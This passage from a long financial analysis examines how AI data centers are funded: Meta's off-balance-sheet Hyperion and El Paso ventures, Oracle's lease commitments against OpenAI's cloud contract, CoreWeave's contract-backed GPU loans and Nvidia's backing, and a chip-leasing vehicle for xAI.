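Meta's own 30-year bonds from October 2025 pay 5.625%, 0.96 percentage points less than the Hyperion notes. On $27.3 billion, the difference starts at about $260 million a year and shrinks as the vehicle repays the debt. The vehicle pays this interest, but Meta's rent has to cover it.

The gap looks somewhat larger when measured by credit spreads. The Hyperion notes paid 2.25 percentage points more than government bonds. In late October 2025, an older Meta bond due in 2054 was trading at a spread of 0.94 points, according to PitchBook's *Meta completes $30B bond deal amid AI investment surge*. The extra cost is therefore about 1.3 points, or $360 million a year. That premium is normal for private credit, which usually yields one to two points more than public bonds, according to Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit*.

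The interest rate may still have been higher than necessary. Within about a week, investors were paying more than 110 cents per dollar of the notes' face value, which gave Pimco a paper gain of about $2 billion. At 110 cents, and assuming equal yearly repayments from 2029, the notes would yield about 5.6%, almost exactly what Meta paid on its own 30-year bonds, so investors were by then treating the vehicle's debt much like Meta's. The risk of default had hardly changed in a week, so the extra interest seems to have compensated the first buyers mainly for taking on a huge and unfamiliar private deal.

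In return for the extra interest, Meta can leave early, though it gives up that benefit if the site has lost much of its value. Meta calls this right "long-term strategic flexibility". It is most useful if Meta no longer needs Hyperion but other companies do, for example because Meta's AI products have failed while demand for AI elsewhere remains strong. If demand for AI data centers falls everywhere, Meta would have to pay under the guarantee.

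Meta also keeps its reported debt lower. It had $58.75 billion of long-term notes at the end of March 2026, and the vehicle's $27.3 billion would have raised that by 46%. Analysts at the BIS say such deals replace upfront capital expenditure with operating expenses spread over many years. Blue Owl's funds pay $21.6 billion of the construction cost. Meta's capital expenditure excludes that amount, so its free cash flow looks stronger during construction. Meta can spend the money on chips instead, and it would cover roughly half of the equipment needed to fill the campus.

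### Hidden debt or shared risk?

Critics see the deal as a form of debt. In The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), the commentator Sa-Pyung Sean Shin argues that moving risks off balance sheets repeats a mistake behind the 2008 financial crisis. In February 2026, Moody's calculated that the five hyperscalers had doubled their lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, and that more than two-thirds of the total was not yet on their balance sheets. It wrote that their disclosures "may not show the full picture". David Gonzales, one of the analysts responsible, told IFR that the accounting for the Hyperion deal did not match its expected economics. Moody's said it was prepared to add such obligations to a company's debt when assessing its credit.

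Defenders of the deal can reply that Meta published its maximum loss, its auditor approved the accounts, and Blue Owl's investors put up money that Meta would otherwise have had to find. S&P thought Meta was free enough to leave that keeping the vehicle's debt off Meta's balance sheet was reasonable, even though a site so important to a company's business would normally be a reason to include the debt.

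"Hidden" is too strong a word for Hyperion itself, because investors who read the notes can find the rent, the guarantee and the maximum loss, although they can't work out how the guarantee will change over time. The claim that the deal shares risk is weaker. Blue Owl's funds bear any fall in value down to the guarantee threshold, and Meta bears nearly all of any further fall. The lenders mainly face the risk that Meta itself cannot pay, and S&P's rating reflects that. Moody's view therefore seems closer to the economics of the deal, even if Meta never has to pay under the guarantee.

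Hyperion's debt lasts until 2049, and instalments paid from rent reduce it gradually, so the vehicle never has to replace a large loan all at once. This removes one of the dangers that the BIS analysts identified, refinancing pressure. Many of the vehicles that failed in 2007 and 2008 had financed long-term mortgage investments with loans lasting weeks or months. When lenders refused to renew those loans, the vehicles had to sell assets or turn to the banks behind them.

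Their warning about guarantees does apply. Meta would be most likely to give up the campus if demand for AI fell, which is also when a data center in rural Louisiana would sell for the least. Meta's other AI investments would probably be losing value at the same time, and other hyperscalers might be leaving their own leases, adding to the supply of empty buildings. S&P's appraisal dates from a period of scarce capacity, so it is limited evidence of what the campus would be worth in such a slump. Pimco and BlackRock manage money for other investors, who could lose money if Meta could not pay.

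### A second deal in El Paso

Meta used the structure again despite Moody's criticism. In March 2026 it classified as held for sale $1.48 billion of data center assets that it planned to contribute to a joint development. On July 28 it announced a venture with BlackRock to build a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, which should begin operating in 2028.

The terms that Meta (2026) published closely follow those of Hyperion:

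| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's stake | 80%, Blue Owl's funds | 80%, BlackRock's funds |
| Development cost | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| Debt raised | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| One-time payment to Meta | about $3 billion | about $1 billion |
| First lease term | 4 years | 4 years |
| Longest possible lease | 20 years | 20 years |
| Initial guarantee threshold | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |

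In both deals, the guarantee threshold is slightly higher than the debt, which supports the view that Meta sized the guarantee to protect the lenders. The two thresholds total about $41 billion. El Paso costs about $14 billion per gigawatt before chips, compared with $13 billion for Hyperion.

Borrowing directly had become more expensive in the meantime. When Meta sold $25 billion of ordinary bonds in April, nearly all of them carried higher risk premiums than in October, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Orders peaked at $96 billion, also lower than in October. The El Paso venture let Meta build another gigawatt without selling a further $12.5 billion of bonds in its own name. Companies other than tenants now give this kind of guarantee too, as the chipmaker Nvidia has done for a data center in Ohio.

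## Long-term cloud contracts: Oracle and OpenAI

Lenders financed Hyperion because Meta, a very profitable company, backed the rent. OpenAI has no comparable profits, but it gets data centers of similar size through multi-year cloud contracts. One of the largest is with Oracle, an old database software company that now rents out AI chips.

### How a promise pays for a cluster

OpenAI commits to paying Oracle for a set amount of capacity over several years. Oracle then signs a lease of 15 to 19 years with a developer that owns the land and constructs the buildings. The developer borrows most of the construction cost from banks, which expect to be repaid from Oracle's rent. Oracle fills the buildings with chips, using its own cash and money raised by selling bonds and new shares. OpenAI starts to pay when the data halls open, and its payments help Oracle pay landlords, suppliers and bondholders.

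Press reports in 2025 put the contract at about $300 billion over roughly five years for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. On average, that comes to:

$300 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ 4.5 gigawatts ≈ $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year

A training run that occupied one gigawatt for three months would therefore account for about $3.3 billion of OpenAI's payments. Building and equipping a gigawatt of capacity would cost well over $30 billion, based on the Hyperion figures. But OpenAI cannot rent the gigawatt for only three months, and over five years it would owe about $67 billion for it.

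OpenAI has already used the arrangement to train its Astra-6 model at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, according to Oracle. In November 2026 Oracle described the site as nearly complete. It had delivered 42% of the site's capacity by June, The Next Web reported. The next campus of about a gigawatt is in Shackelford County, also in Texas, where Oracle expected to hand over racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips within weeks.

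### What the two companies have confirmed

Neither company has published the $300 billion figure. Cape Fear Advisors searched Oracle's filings and both companies' statements for it in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, a close reading of Oracle's annual report, and found nothing. The closest disclosure is in a June 2025 filing, where Oracle reported a contract with an unnamed customer worth more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. That description would fit a contract worth $35 billion a year as well as one worth $60 billion.

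Oracle's remaining performance obligations, the value of services that customers have agreed to buy and Oracle has yet to deliver, give indirect support. They jumped from $138 billion to $455 billion in the quarter to August 2025, when Oracle signed four contracts with three customers. CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* attributes most of the $317 billion increase to one five-year contract for $300 billion. The other three contracts would then have averaged several billion dollars each, which matches Oracle's description of all four as "multi-billion-dollar" deals.

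Oracle's contracted revenue has kept growing, to $638 billion in May 2026 and $664 billion in August. If the reported size of OpenAI's contract is right and OpenAI has not yet used much of it, OpenAI accounts for just under half of the total. In June, Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, said she expected about $77 billion of the $638 billion to become revenue within 12 months and another $217 billion over the following two years, according to The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026). That leaves about $345 billion for the years after May 2029.

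Oracle has also changed its contract terms. In some new contracts, the customer pays in advance so that Oracle can buy the chips, and in others the customer buys the chips and Oracle installs them. In March 2026 Oracle said that most of its latest large AI contracts worked in one of these ways and should not require it to raise more money. By May, customers had prepaid or supplied about $75 billion of the contracted total, or roughly 12%. Oracle does not disclose how much of this came from OpenAI. The change protects Oracle's finances, but a customer that has to provide the chips gets much less financing from the contract.

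### Oracle's finances

The table shows how quickly Oracle's spending has outgrown its cash. The annual figures come from its accounts, and those for the latest quarter come from its September results release (Oracle, 2026).

| $ billion | Year to May 2025 | Year to May 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted future revenue, end of period | 138 | 638 | 664 |
| Revenue | 57.4 | 67.4 | 19.3 |
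| Operating cash flow | 20.8 | 32.0 | 23 |
| Capital expenditure | 21.2 | 55.7 | 28 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 | −5 |
| Bonds and other borrowing, end of period | 92.6 | 129.5 | – |

Oracle's capital expenditure repeatedly exceeded its forecasts. In September 2025 it expected to spend about $35 billion in fiscal 2026. In December it raised the forecast to about $50 billion, and its shares fell 11% the next day (Fortune (2025)). It spent $55.7 billion that fiscal year. For fiscal 2027, managers expect $90 billion to $95 billion, according to media reports cited in 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026).

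The summer's record operating cash flow is less impressive than it looks, because AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings* notes that it included customers' prepayments. Oracle still has to deliver that computing power, and it will collect less cash when it does. Cape Fear Advisors found that in fiscal 2026 accountants treated $4.6 billion of prepayments partly as borrowing, because the money had arrived so far ahead of delivery. No prepayments were treated this way in the two previous years.

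Oracle filled the rest of the gap from investors. During calendar 2026 it raised about $70 billion:

| 2026 | Debt, $ billion | Shares, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| February: bonds, and preferred stock that converts into ordinary shares in 2029 | 25 | 5 |
| June–August: gradual sale of ordinary shares | – | 20 |
| November: bonds and shares, in the even split Oracle had planned | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 35 |

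Brill's count predates the November bonds, so Oracle's total for the year is about $10 billion higher than the $25 billion in the earlier table of hyperscalers' bonds. Relying on share sales is expensive for existing owners because Oracle was selling at low prices. By late October its share price had fallen about a third since the start of the year and about 60% since October 2025.

The Next Web reported that in March Oracle also began cutting up to 30,000 jobs, about 18% of its workforce. The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that this would free $8 billion to $10 billion a year, around a tenth of Oracle's expected capital expenditure for fiscal 2027.

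Lenders have become more cautious. Oracle paid 5.95% on 30-year bonds in September 2025 and 6.7% in February 2026. Cape Fear Advisors found increases of 0.67 to 0.75 percentage points across Oracle's longest bonds, although a rise in government yields may explain part of that. Fortune reported that a measure of Oracle's credit risk reached a 16-year high in December 2025.

On a call with analysts in December, Oracle described keeping an investment-grade rating as a "foundational principle" (AllMind's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*). After its filing that month, Moody's and S&P both had negative outlooks on the company, while Fitch rated it BBB with a stable outlook (CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*). In July 2026, S&P lowered its rating to the lowest level that is still investment grade. Another cut would take the S&P rating below investment grade, and some funds aren't allowed to hold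 bonds rated that low.

### Leases that outlast the customer

At the end of May 2026, Oracle had $260 billion of signed leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers, up from $100 billion in August 2025 and $248 billion in November 2025. Oracle doesn't record these commitments on its balance sheet until the leases start, so they are in addition to the $38 billion of lease liabilities already there.

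OpenAI's reported contract lasts about five years. The table compares it with what Oracle owes to others.

| | Amount, $ billion | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported payments to Oracle | about 300 | about 5 years |
| Oracle's rent on leases yet to start | 260 | 15 to 19 years |
| Oracle's borrowing at May 2026 | 130 | 90 falls due after May 2031, the last of it in 2066 |

If the average lease lasts 17 years and the rent is level, Oracle will owe its landlords about $15 billion a year. OpenAI's payments, at an average of $60 billion a year, would cover that easily while the contract runs, though Oracle must also pay for chips, electricity and interest. The danger comes afterwards. With five years of rent paid, Oracle would still owe:

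$260 billion × 12 ÷ 17 ≈ $184 billion

If OpenAI leaves at that point and Oracle can re-let the buildings for only half the rent it pays, Oracle would lose about $7.6 billion a year for 12 years, or $92 billion in total. This overstates the exposure because it assumes that all the new sites serve OpenAI, and Oracle has other AI customers. Oracle warns investors that lease terms "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts".

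Meta kept the right to leave Hyperion after four years and gave lenders a guarantee in exchange. Oracle has signed long leases, but its main customer has a short contract, so Oracle bears the risk that the contract isn't renewed. There is a reasonable case for taking that risk. A building with a working grid connection will probably outlast several generations of chips, and other tenants should want it as long as power is scarce. The contract's five years are also close to the useful life of the chips, which are the larger part of the cost. If OpenAI pays in full, Oracle may recover most of what it spent on equipment before the contract ends and have only the rent left to worry about.

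The data center developers also borrow. In October 2025, press reports described about $38 billion of bank loans for two campuses that Vantage Data Centers was building for Oracle, in Shackelford County and in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Oracle's debt doesn't include these loans, and the banks lose money only if Oracle stops paying and the site is worth less than the loan. In one case, Oracle guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of a landlord's borrowing, due in September 2026.

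Oracle also has an older business, software support, that depends little on OpenAI. Customers paid $19.8 billion for it in fiscal 2026, almost the same as in each of the two previous years. Rent on the new leases, at $15.3 billion a year, plus the $4.6 billion of interest that Oracle paid in fiscal 2026, would use up all of that revenue before Oracle paid its support staff. Oracle would have other income, including from its business software, but its older products alone could not comfortably cover the new commitments.

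### Can OpenAI pay?

Oracle is one of OpenAI's several suppliers. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. By February 2026, according to press reports, OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. That is about 30% less than the $875 billion that five years at Altman's average rate would come to. The two figures may not be comparable, because a spending plan can leave out options and agreements that OpenAI never meant to use in full.

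Even the lower figure leaves little room, because OpenAI also agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. The Microsoft and Oracle contracts total $550 billion, although some of the payments may fall after 2030.

Microsoft's accounts are the best evidence of what OpenAI pays in practice. Its quarterly filing of October 2026 reportedly shows $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in one quarter and $7.2 billion of receivables, the money OpenAI still owed. The receivables equal about 65 days of revenue. A business customer that pays its bills within two months would produce a similar figure, so this is not a sign that OpenAI is paying late, but it means Microsoft is in effect lending OpenAI $7.2 billion at any time. Some of the revenue may not be for compute, since OpenAI has also paid Microsoft a share of its sales.

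There is much less evidence on OpenAI's own revenue. *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, puts annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion and attributes the $70 billion that investors had been quoting to a difference in accounting. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would take up 80% of its revenue at $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, and 57% at $70 billion a year.

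The Oracle contract would add an average of $60 billion a year to OpenAI's costs. If OpenAI also kept paying Microsoft $40 billion a year, the two bills would total $100 billion, twice the lower estimate of its revenue, before it paid staff or any other supplier. OpenAI pays only as Oracle opens capacity, so it will not owe the full amount at once.

OpenAI defends its commitments by pointing to its expected growth. When Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure, he expected annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025 and to reach hundreds of billions by 2030. He argued that OpenAI was more likely to suffer from too little computing power than from too much, and said it did not want government guarantees for its data centers. Revenue of $50 billion by October 2026 would mean growth of about 2.5 times in under a year. The same growth again would bring revenue to $125 billion in the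 second half of 2027, enough to cover both bills with $25 billion to spare. With half that percentage growth, revenue would reach only about $87 billion, and investors would have to cover the shortfall.

Investors have so far been willing to fund OpenAI, which closed a round with $122 billion of committed capital in March 2026. If the company ran short by $50 billion a year, that sum would last less than two and a half years, and OpenAI may already have spent some of it. Suppliers have offered other kinds of help, including Nvidia's guarantee of a data center in Ohio and AMD's share warrants.

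Unlike an ordinary customer's, OpenAI's ability to pay Oracle depends partly on investors' opinion of it. Investors would be least willing to put in more money if OpenAI's growth slowed, which is also when it would need the money most.

### Oracle's answer

At an investor day on October 28, 2026, Oracle capped new outside funding at $20 billion for fiscal 2027 to 2030, excluding refinancing of old debt and the $20 billion of shares it had already sold. It expected capital expenditure to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Analysts had expected free cash flow to be negative again in 2029, 财联社 reported, and the shares rose 10.7%. In *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* (2026), Ehsan left open whether the numbers would add up.

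Oracle raised the $20 billion in November and announced on November 20 that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. In the statement, posted a minute after US markets closed, Oracle dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary as "incorrect and wrong" (Dina 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The funding includes vendor financing, but Oracle said the funding did not depend on further talks with suppliers.

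The claim is plausible for fiscal 2027. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Oracle expected to spend about $70 billion, net of $20 billion to $25 billion in customer prepayments, and to raise $40 billion, which it has now done. The remaining $30 billion is less than Oracle's operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, and Oracle started fiscal 2027 with $32 billion of cash and securities.

Later years are harder to judge because they depend on customers. If Oracle spends $90 billion again in fiscal 2028, it would have to generate more than $45 billion of operating cash in the second half alone, compared with $32 billion in all of fiscal 2026. Under Maxson's timetable, new revenue would average about $108 billion a year over fiscal 2028 and 2029, which is enough to make this possible. OpenAI's $60 billion would be more than half of that.

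Oracle's revenue forecasts have been more reliable than its statements about fundraising. It predicted $18 billion of cloud infrastructure revenue for fiscal 2026 and took in $18.1 billion. Revenue in the following quarter was $7.4 billion, close to the pace it needs to meet its $32 billion forecast for fiscal 2027. The bigger test is fiscal 2028, for which it forecasts $73 billion, more than double the 2027 figure. On fundraising, Oracle said in February 2026 that it did not expect to sell any more bonds that year beyond a plan to raise up to $50 billion. It completed that plan over the summer, and a further sale in November exceeded it by $20 billion.

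Oracle's statement also concerns its own ability to build, not OpenAI's ability to pay. If OpenAI paid half of the reported average, Oracle would receive $30 billion a year less. Oracle would already have bought the chips and signed the leases, so most of its costs would stay the same, and the shortfall could eliminate all the free cash flow it is promising for fiscal 2029.

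## Loans secured on chips: CoreWeave and xAI

CoreWeave rents out AI chips and makes a loss, yet it owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. It has neither the older businesses nor the investment-grade rating that won investors' trust and let Oracle raise $70 billion in a year. Lenders instead supplied much of CoreWeave's money against its chips and its customers' contracts to use them.

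### How a chip loan works

CoreWeave first signs a take-or-pay contract with a customer. It then sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and buy the servers, and banks and investment funds agree to lend to that subsidiary. The lenders pay out the loan, known as a delayed draw term loan, in stages as equipment arrives. The subsidiary pledges its servers and the contract as collateral, and its parent pledges the subsidiary's shares. Once the chips are running, the customer's payments cover operating costs, interest and part of the principal each month.

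Lenders cap the loan at a percentage of the equipment's price, and CoreWeave raises the rest by selling shares and bonds or asking customers to pay in advance. Equipment manufacturers also give it credit (vendor financing). CoreWeave owed them $4.7 billion in March 2026, at an interest rate of about 10%.

### Meta's contract and an $8.5 billion loan

The largest of these loans dates from March 30, 2026. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), its subsidiary CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII can borrow up to $8.5 billion until June 2027 and must repay it all by March 2032. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identifies Meta as the customer whose contracts, worth at least $19 billion, back the loan.

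The floating-rate part of the loan costs 2.25 percentage points more than SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing between financial firms. CoreWeave (2026) put the effective rate, including fees, at 7% in its report for the quarter to March. Suppose the subsidiary draws the full amount and repays it in 57 equal monthly payments from July 2027. Each payment would be:

$8.5 billion × 0.00583 ÷ (1 − 1.00583⁻⁵⁷) ≈ $176 million

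The payments total about $10 billion, roughly half of what Meta has agreed to pay. The other half has to cover electricity, rent and staff. From July 2027 at the latest, the subsidiary's cash after running costs must be at least 1.15 times the interest and principal due (a debt service coverage ratio of 1.15), or about $202 million a month in this example. The subsidiary must also hold about three months of payments and running costs in reserve.

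Meta still owes the money if it stops using the chips. Lenders could lose money if Meta cannot pay, or if the contract ends early because CoreWeave fails to deliver. Serious trouble with a major contract counts as a default, which allows the lenders to demand repayment and take over the subsidiary and its servers. They can collect from CoreWeave itself only for specified "bad acts", so the loan is almost entirely non-recourse.

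If the contract collapsed after two years of repayments, the lenders would still be owed $5.3 billion over 33 monthly payments. Renting the chips to somebody else for $100 million a month after costs would bring in $3.3 billion over those 33 months. The lenders would lose at least $2 billion, minus whatever the chips were worth at the end. A collapse is unlikely while Meta is highly profitable, which is why the loan is rated investment grade even though CoreWeave's own bonds are not.

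The terms get tougher when the customers are weaker or unnamed. The table compares four loans.

| Loan | $ billion | Customers | Interest | Final repayment | Minimum coverage ratio | Full claim on CoreWeave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.6 | OpenAI | 9%, with fees | August 2030 | 1.40 | Yes |
| March 2026 | 8.5 | Meta | SOFR + 2.25 points | March 2032 | 1.15 | No |
| May 2026 | 3.1 | not named | SOFR + 4.5 points | November 2031 | 1.35 | Yes |
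| August 2026 | 2.6 | reportedly Anthropic and two trading firms | SOFR + 5.5 points | September 2031 | 1.35 | Yes |

The May terms come from CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) of that month. At a ratio of 1.15, the subsidiary's cash can fall 13% before it fails to cover the payments, compared with 29% at a ratio of 1.40.

### When the customer is OpenAI

CoreWeave (2025) announced that the July 2025 loan would speed up its delivery of services to OpenAI. Five months later the lenders agreed to relax the loan's terms. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), published with its annual report, postponed the coverage test until October 2027.

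A separate test, which started in February 2026, compares the amounts CoreWeave has billed with those in a financial forecast, and the ratio must be at least 0.85. The formula compares three months of bills with the cash forecast to arrive a year later, which suggests that OpenAI has about 360 days to pay. Microsoft, by comparison, was owed about 65 days' worth of OpenAI's payments. CoreWeave is therefore lending OpenAI the cost of nearly a year of computing, using money it has borrowed at 9%.

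CoreWeave can also pass the billing test by putting its own money into the subsidiary, which counts as if OpenAI had paid it. Until late October 2026 it could do this as often as it liked, and it may still do so in up to three months out of four. The rule protects lenders from a temporary delay, such as a late data center, but protects them less if OpenAI's finances deteriorate, because CoreWeave would then need to raise the money from investors who had just seen one of its main customers get into trouble.

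### The August 2026 loan

Until August 2026, customers' contracts lasted at least as long as the loans they supported. The $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave (2026) announced on August 10 runs for about five years, but the customer contracts supporting it average only three. CoreWeave said lenders were "signalling confidence" in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips.

The pricing of CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan suggests that investors had doubts about it. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that the arrangers first offered investors 4.25 to 4.5 points over SOFR and a purchase price of 99 cents on the dollar. The final spread was 5.5 points, and reports put the purchase price as low as 97 cents. Moody's and Fitch both rated the loan just below investment grade. According to The Energy Mag, Bloomberg had linked the contracts behind the loan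 to Anthropic and the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading.

If SOFR is about 4% and CoreWeave repays the loan in equal monthly payments from January 2027, it would still owe about $1.1 billion, or 42% of the loan, when a three-year contract starting that month ended. It would then need renewals or new customers to bring in at least $57 million a month after running costs for another 21 months. Lenders may have insisted on faster repayment, which would reduce the risk from contracts not being renewed.

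CoreWeave guarantees the whole loan, so lenders can seek repayment from the company if the chips sit idle. But idle chips would probably mean that demand had fallen generally, and CoreWeave would then have trouble renewing its other contracts too. In return for the guarantee, the company can now borrow against the shorter contracts that many ordinary businesses prefer, which often bring higher prices.

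### Growing revenue, growing debt

CoreWeave's revenue and debt both grew very quickly in 2026. The September figures come from Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026), and most of the June figures come from Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026).

| $ billion | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
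|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.08 | 2.58 | 3.66 |
| Net interest expense | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Net loss | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Debt, end of period | 25.1 | about 35 | 46.9 |
| Contracted future revenue, end of period | 99.4 | 104 | 132.5 |

Interest fell from 26% of revenue in the first quarter to 23% in the third, and some of the newest debt is for chips that are not yet bringing in revenue. Operating income in the third quarter was $207 million, a quarter of the interest bill. The company can continue operating because customers pay in advance and lenders keep lending. It expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits between November and January.

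CoreWeave plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* puts its spending at $6.8 billion in the first quarter and $9.4 billion in the second, which leaves at least $20 billion for the second half.

Repayments also come due much sooner than on Alphabet's bonds. CoreWeave owed $25.1 billion in March and had to repay $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2027. It also had $40.7 billion of leases yet to start, mostly for data centers, and had agreed to pay about $19 billion more over 16 years for a 525-megawatt site. Many of these leases, like Oracle's, will outlast the company's contracts with its customers.

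Two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter. A year earlier, the largest customer accounted for 72%. CoreWeave's quarterly report does not name them, but Microsoft was the largest customer in 2024, with 62% of revenue. New contracts with Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have spread the risk among more companies. Some of this diversification replaces a very safe customer, Microsoft, with riskier ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on investors' money.

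Investors already treat CoreWeave's general promises very differently from its chip loans. The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in November that the company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. CoreWeave was instead preparing another investment-grade loan backed by contracts, at a likely yield of 7% to 7.5%. This is about half what its junk bonds pay, according to Dina, which implies 14% to 15% for the bonds. For a company that can afford $1 billion a year over five years, the difference matters:

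- at 7.25%, the payments support a loan of about $4.1 billion
- at 14.5%, they support about $3.4 billion

Pledging the chips and a good customer's contract thus buys about a fifth more computing power for the same payments.

### How fast do chips lose value?

Companies assume different useful lives for their chips. CoreWeave uses six years for its computing equipment, and its first-quarter depreciation of $1.1 billion, on an average of $28 billion of assets in use, implies a little over six. Nebius, another neocloud, has used four years. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers from five years to five and a half.

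The depreciation period can determine whether a neocloud reports a profit. CoreWeave had $26.6 billion of computing equipment in March 2026. Depreciating it over six years costs $4.4 billion a year, while depreciating it over four years costs $6.7 billion. The extra $2.2 billion a year, or about $550 million a quarter, would have turned the third quarter's operating income into a loss of more than $340 million. The depreciation period doesn't change how much cash CoreWeave receives.

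Critics such as Michael Burry think the longer useful lives make profits look higher than they are. He estimated in November 2025 that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argues that a chip may work for six years, but Nvidia now introduces a better one about every year, and customers will pay less for the old one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lent the critics some support in March 2025 when he joked that nobody would want the previous generation once its successor was shipping in volume. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that he did not want to be stuck with years of depreciation on a single generation of chips.

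Defenders reply that chips too slow for the largest training runs can still answer users' questions or train small models. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in November 2025 that when a customer's contract for H100 chips expired, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. In August 2026, according to Fortune, he told analysts that even CoreWeave's older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but independent price data are consistent with his claims. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the rent for an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, at about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, on one-year contracts.

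Old chips can stay in use for a long time because they cost little to run. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.5 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs roughly 15 cents an hour, a small fraction of the rent. An owner with spare power should keep it running until the rent falls close to its running costs. But at a site with no spare power, newer chips might earn more from the same electricity, even after the owner pays for them, so the owner could have reason to replace old chips that still work and make money.

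The 2026 prices are therefore good evidence against a life of two or three years for chips bought in 2022 and 2023, but weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026. Owners are installing far more of these newer chips, which will not reach their fourth year until around 2030. Rents had also fallen steeply in the two years before the rebound. Even if chips do last six years on average, their value could drop much faster in the early years than it would under equal yearly charges.

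Lenders don't have to accept the borrower's accounting. The *Credit Agreement* (2026) for CoreWeave's May loan includes its own spreadsheet of chip depreciation and a separate repayment schedule. When a customer's contract lasts as long as the loan, lenders depend mainly on that customer to pay, and shareholders bear the risk of what the chips will earn afterwards. The August loan moved some of that risk to lenders.

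### Nvidia's support

Nvidia supplies most of CoreWeave's chips and owns part of the company. It first invested in 2023, and in January 2026 it bought another $2 billion of shares. According to CoreWeave's report for that quarter, the company sold 23 million new shares at $87.20 each, about 4% of CoreWeave's total. On August 10 the shares closed at $88.19, about 1% above the price Nvidia paid.

The $2 billion is only about 5% of CoreWeave's planned capital expenditure for 2026, but equity can support a larger amount of debt. If lenders cover 80% of the cost of new servers, $2 billion of equity is enough to buy $10 billion of them, and much of that money returns to Nvidia as sales.

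Nvidia also agreed in September 2025 to buy cloud capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers. The agreement, which CoreWeave (2025) valued at $6.3 billion, lasts until April 2032. This gives CoreWeave some protection when it builds capacity before signing customers for it.

Nvidia's promise looked substantial when CoreWeave's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion. Spread over about six and a half years, it comes to almost $1 billion a year, or less than 7% of CoreWeave's revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. It would help offset the loss of a medium-sized customer but could not make up for losing Meta or OpenAI. Like Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, the promise would probably cost the company behind it most in a slump, when Nvidia's own chip sales would also be falling.

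Chip lending is now part of Nvidia's wider sales effort. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan to raise $500 billion of financing for AI infrastructure with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield. Nvidia's guarantees for other customers, including OpenAI, are far larger than its promise to CoreWeave.

### The vehicle that leases chips to xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, obtained chips in a more direct way. CoreWeave owns its chips, runs them and sells computing time. For xAI, investors set up a special-purpose vehicle that buys Nvidia chips and leases them to xAI, which installs and runs them in its own data center in Memphis, Tennessee.

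The investment firm Valor Equity Partners organized the vehicle, Valor Compute Infrastructure. Press reports in October 2025 put its planned size at $20 billion, with about $7.5 billion from shareholders and up to $12.5 billion of debt. Nvidia was to invest up to $2 billion, and Apollo and Diameter Capital Partners were expected to be among the lenders. The lease was to last five years.

The first large purchase the investors confirmed was smaller. In January 2026 Apollo announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for the vehicle to buy $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips. Debt made up 65% of the price, close to the 62.5% in the original plan. xAI's subsidiary pays for rent, insurance and maintenance. SpaceX bought xAI a month later, so the tenant now belongs to a much larger company.

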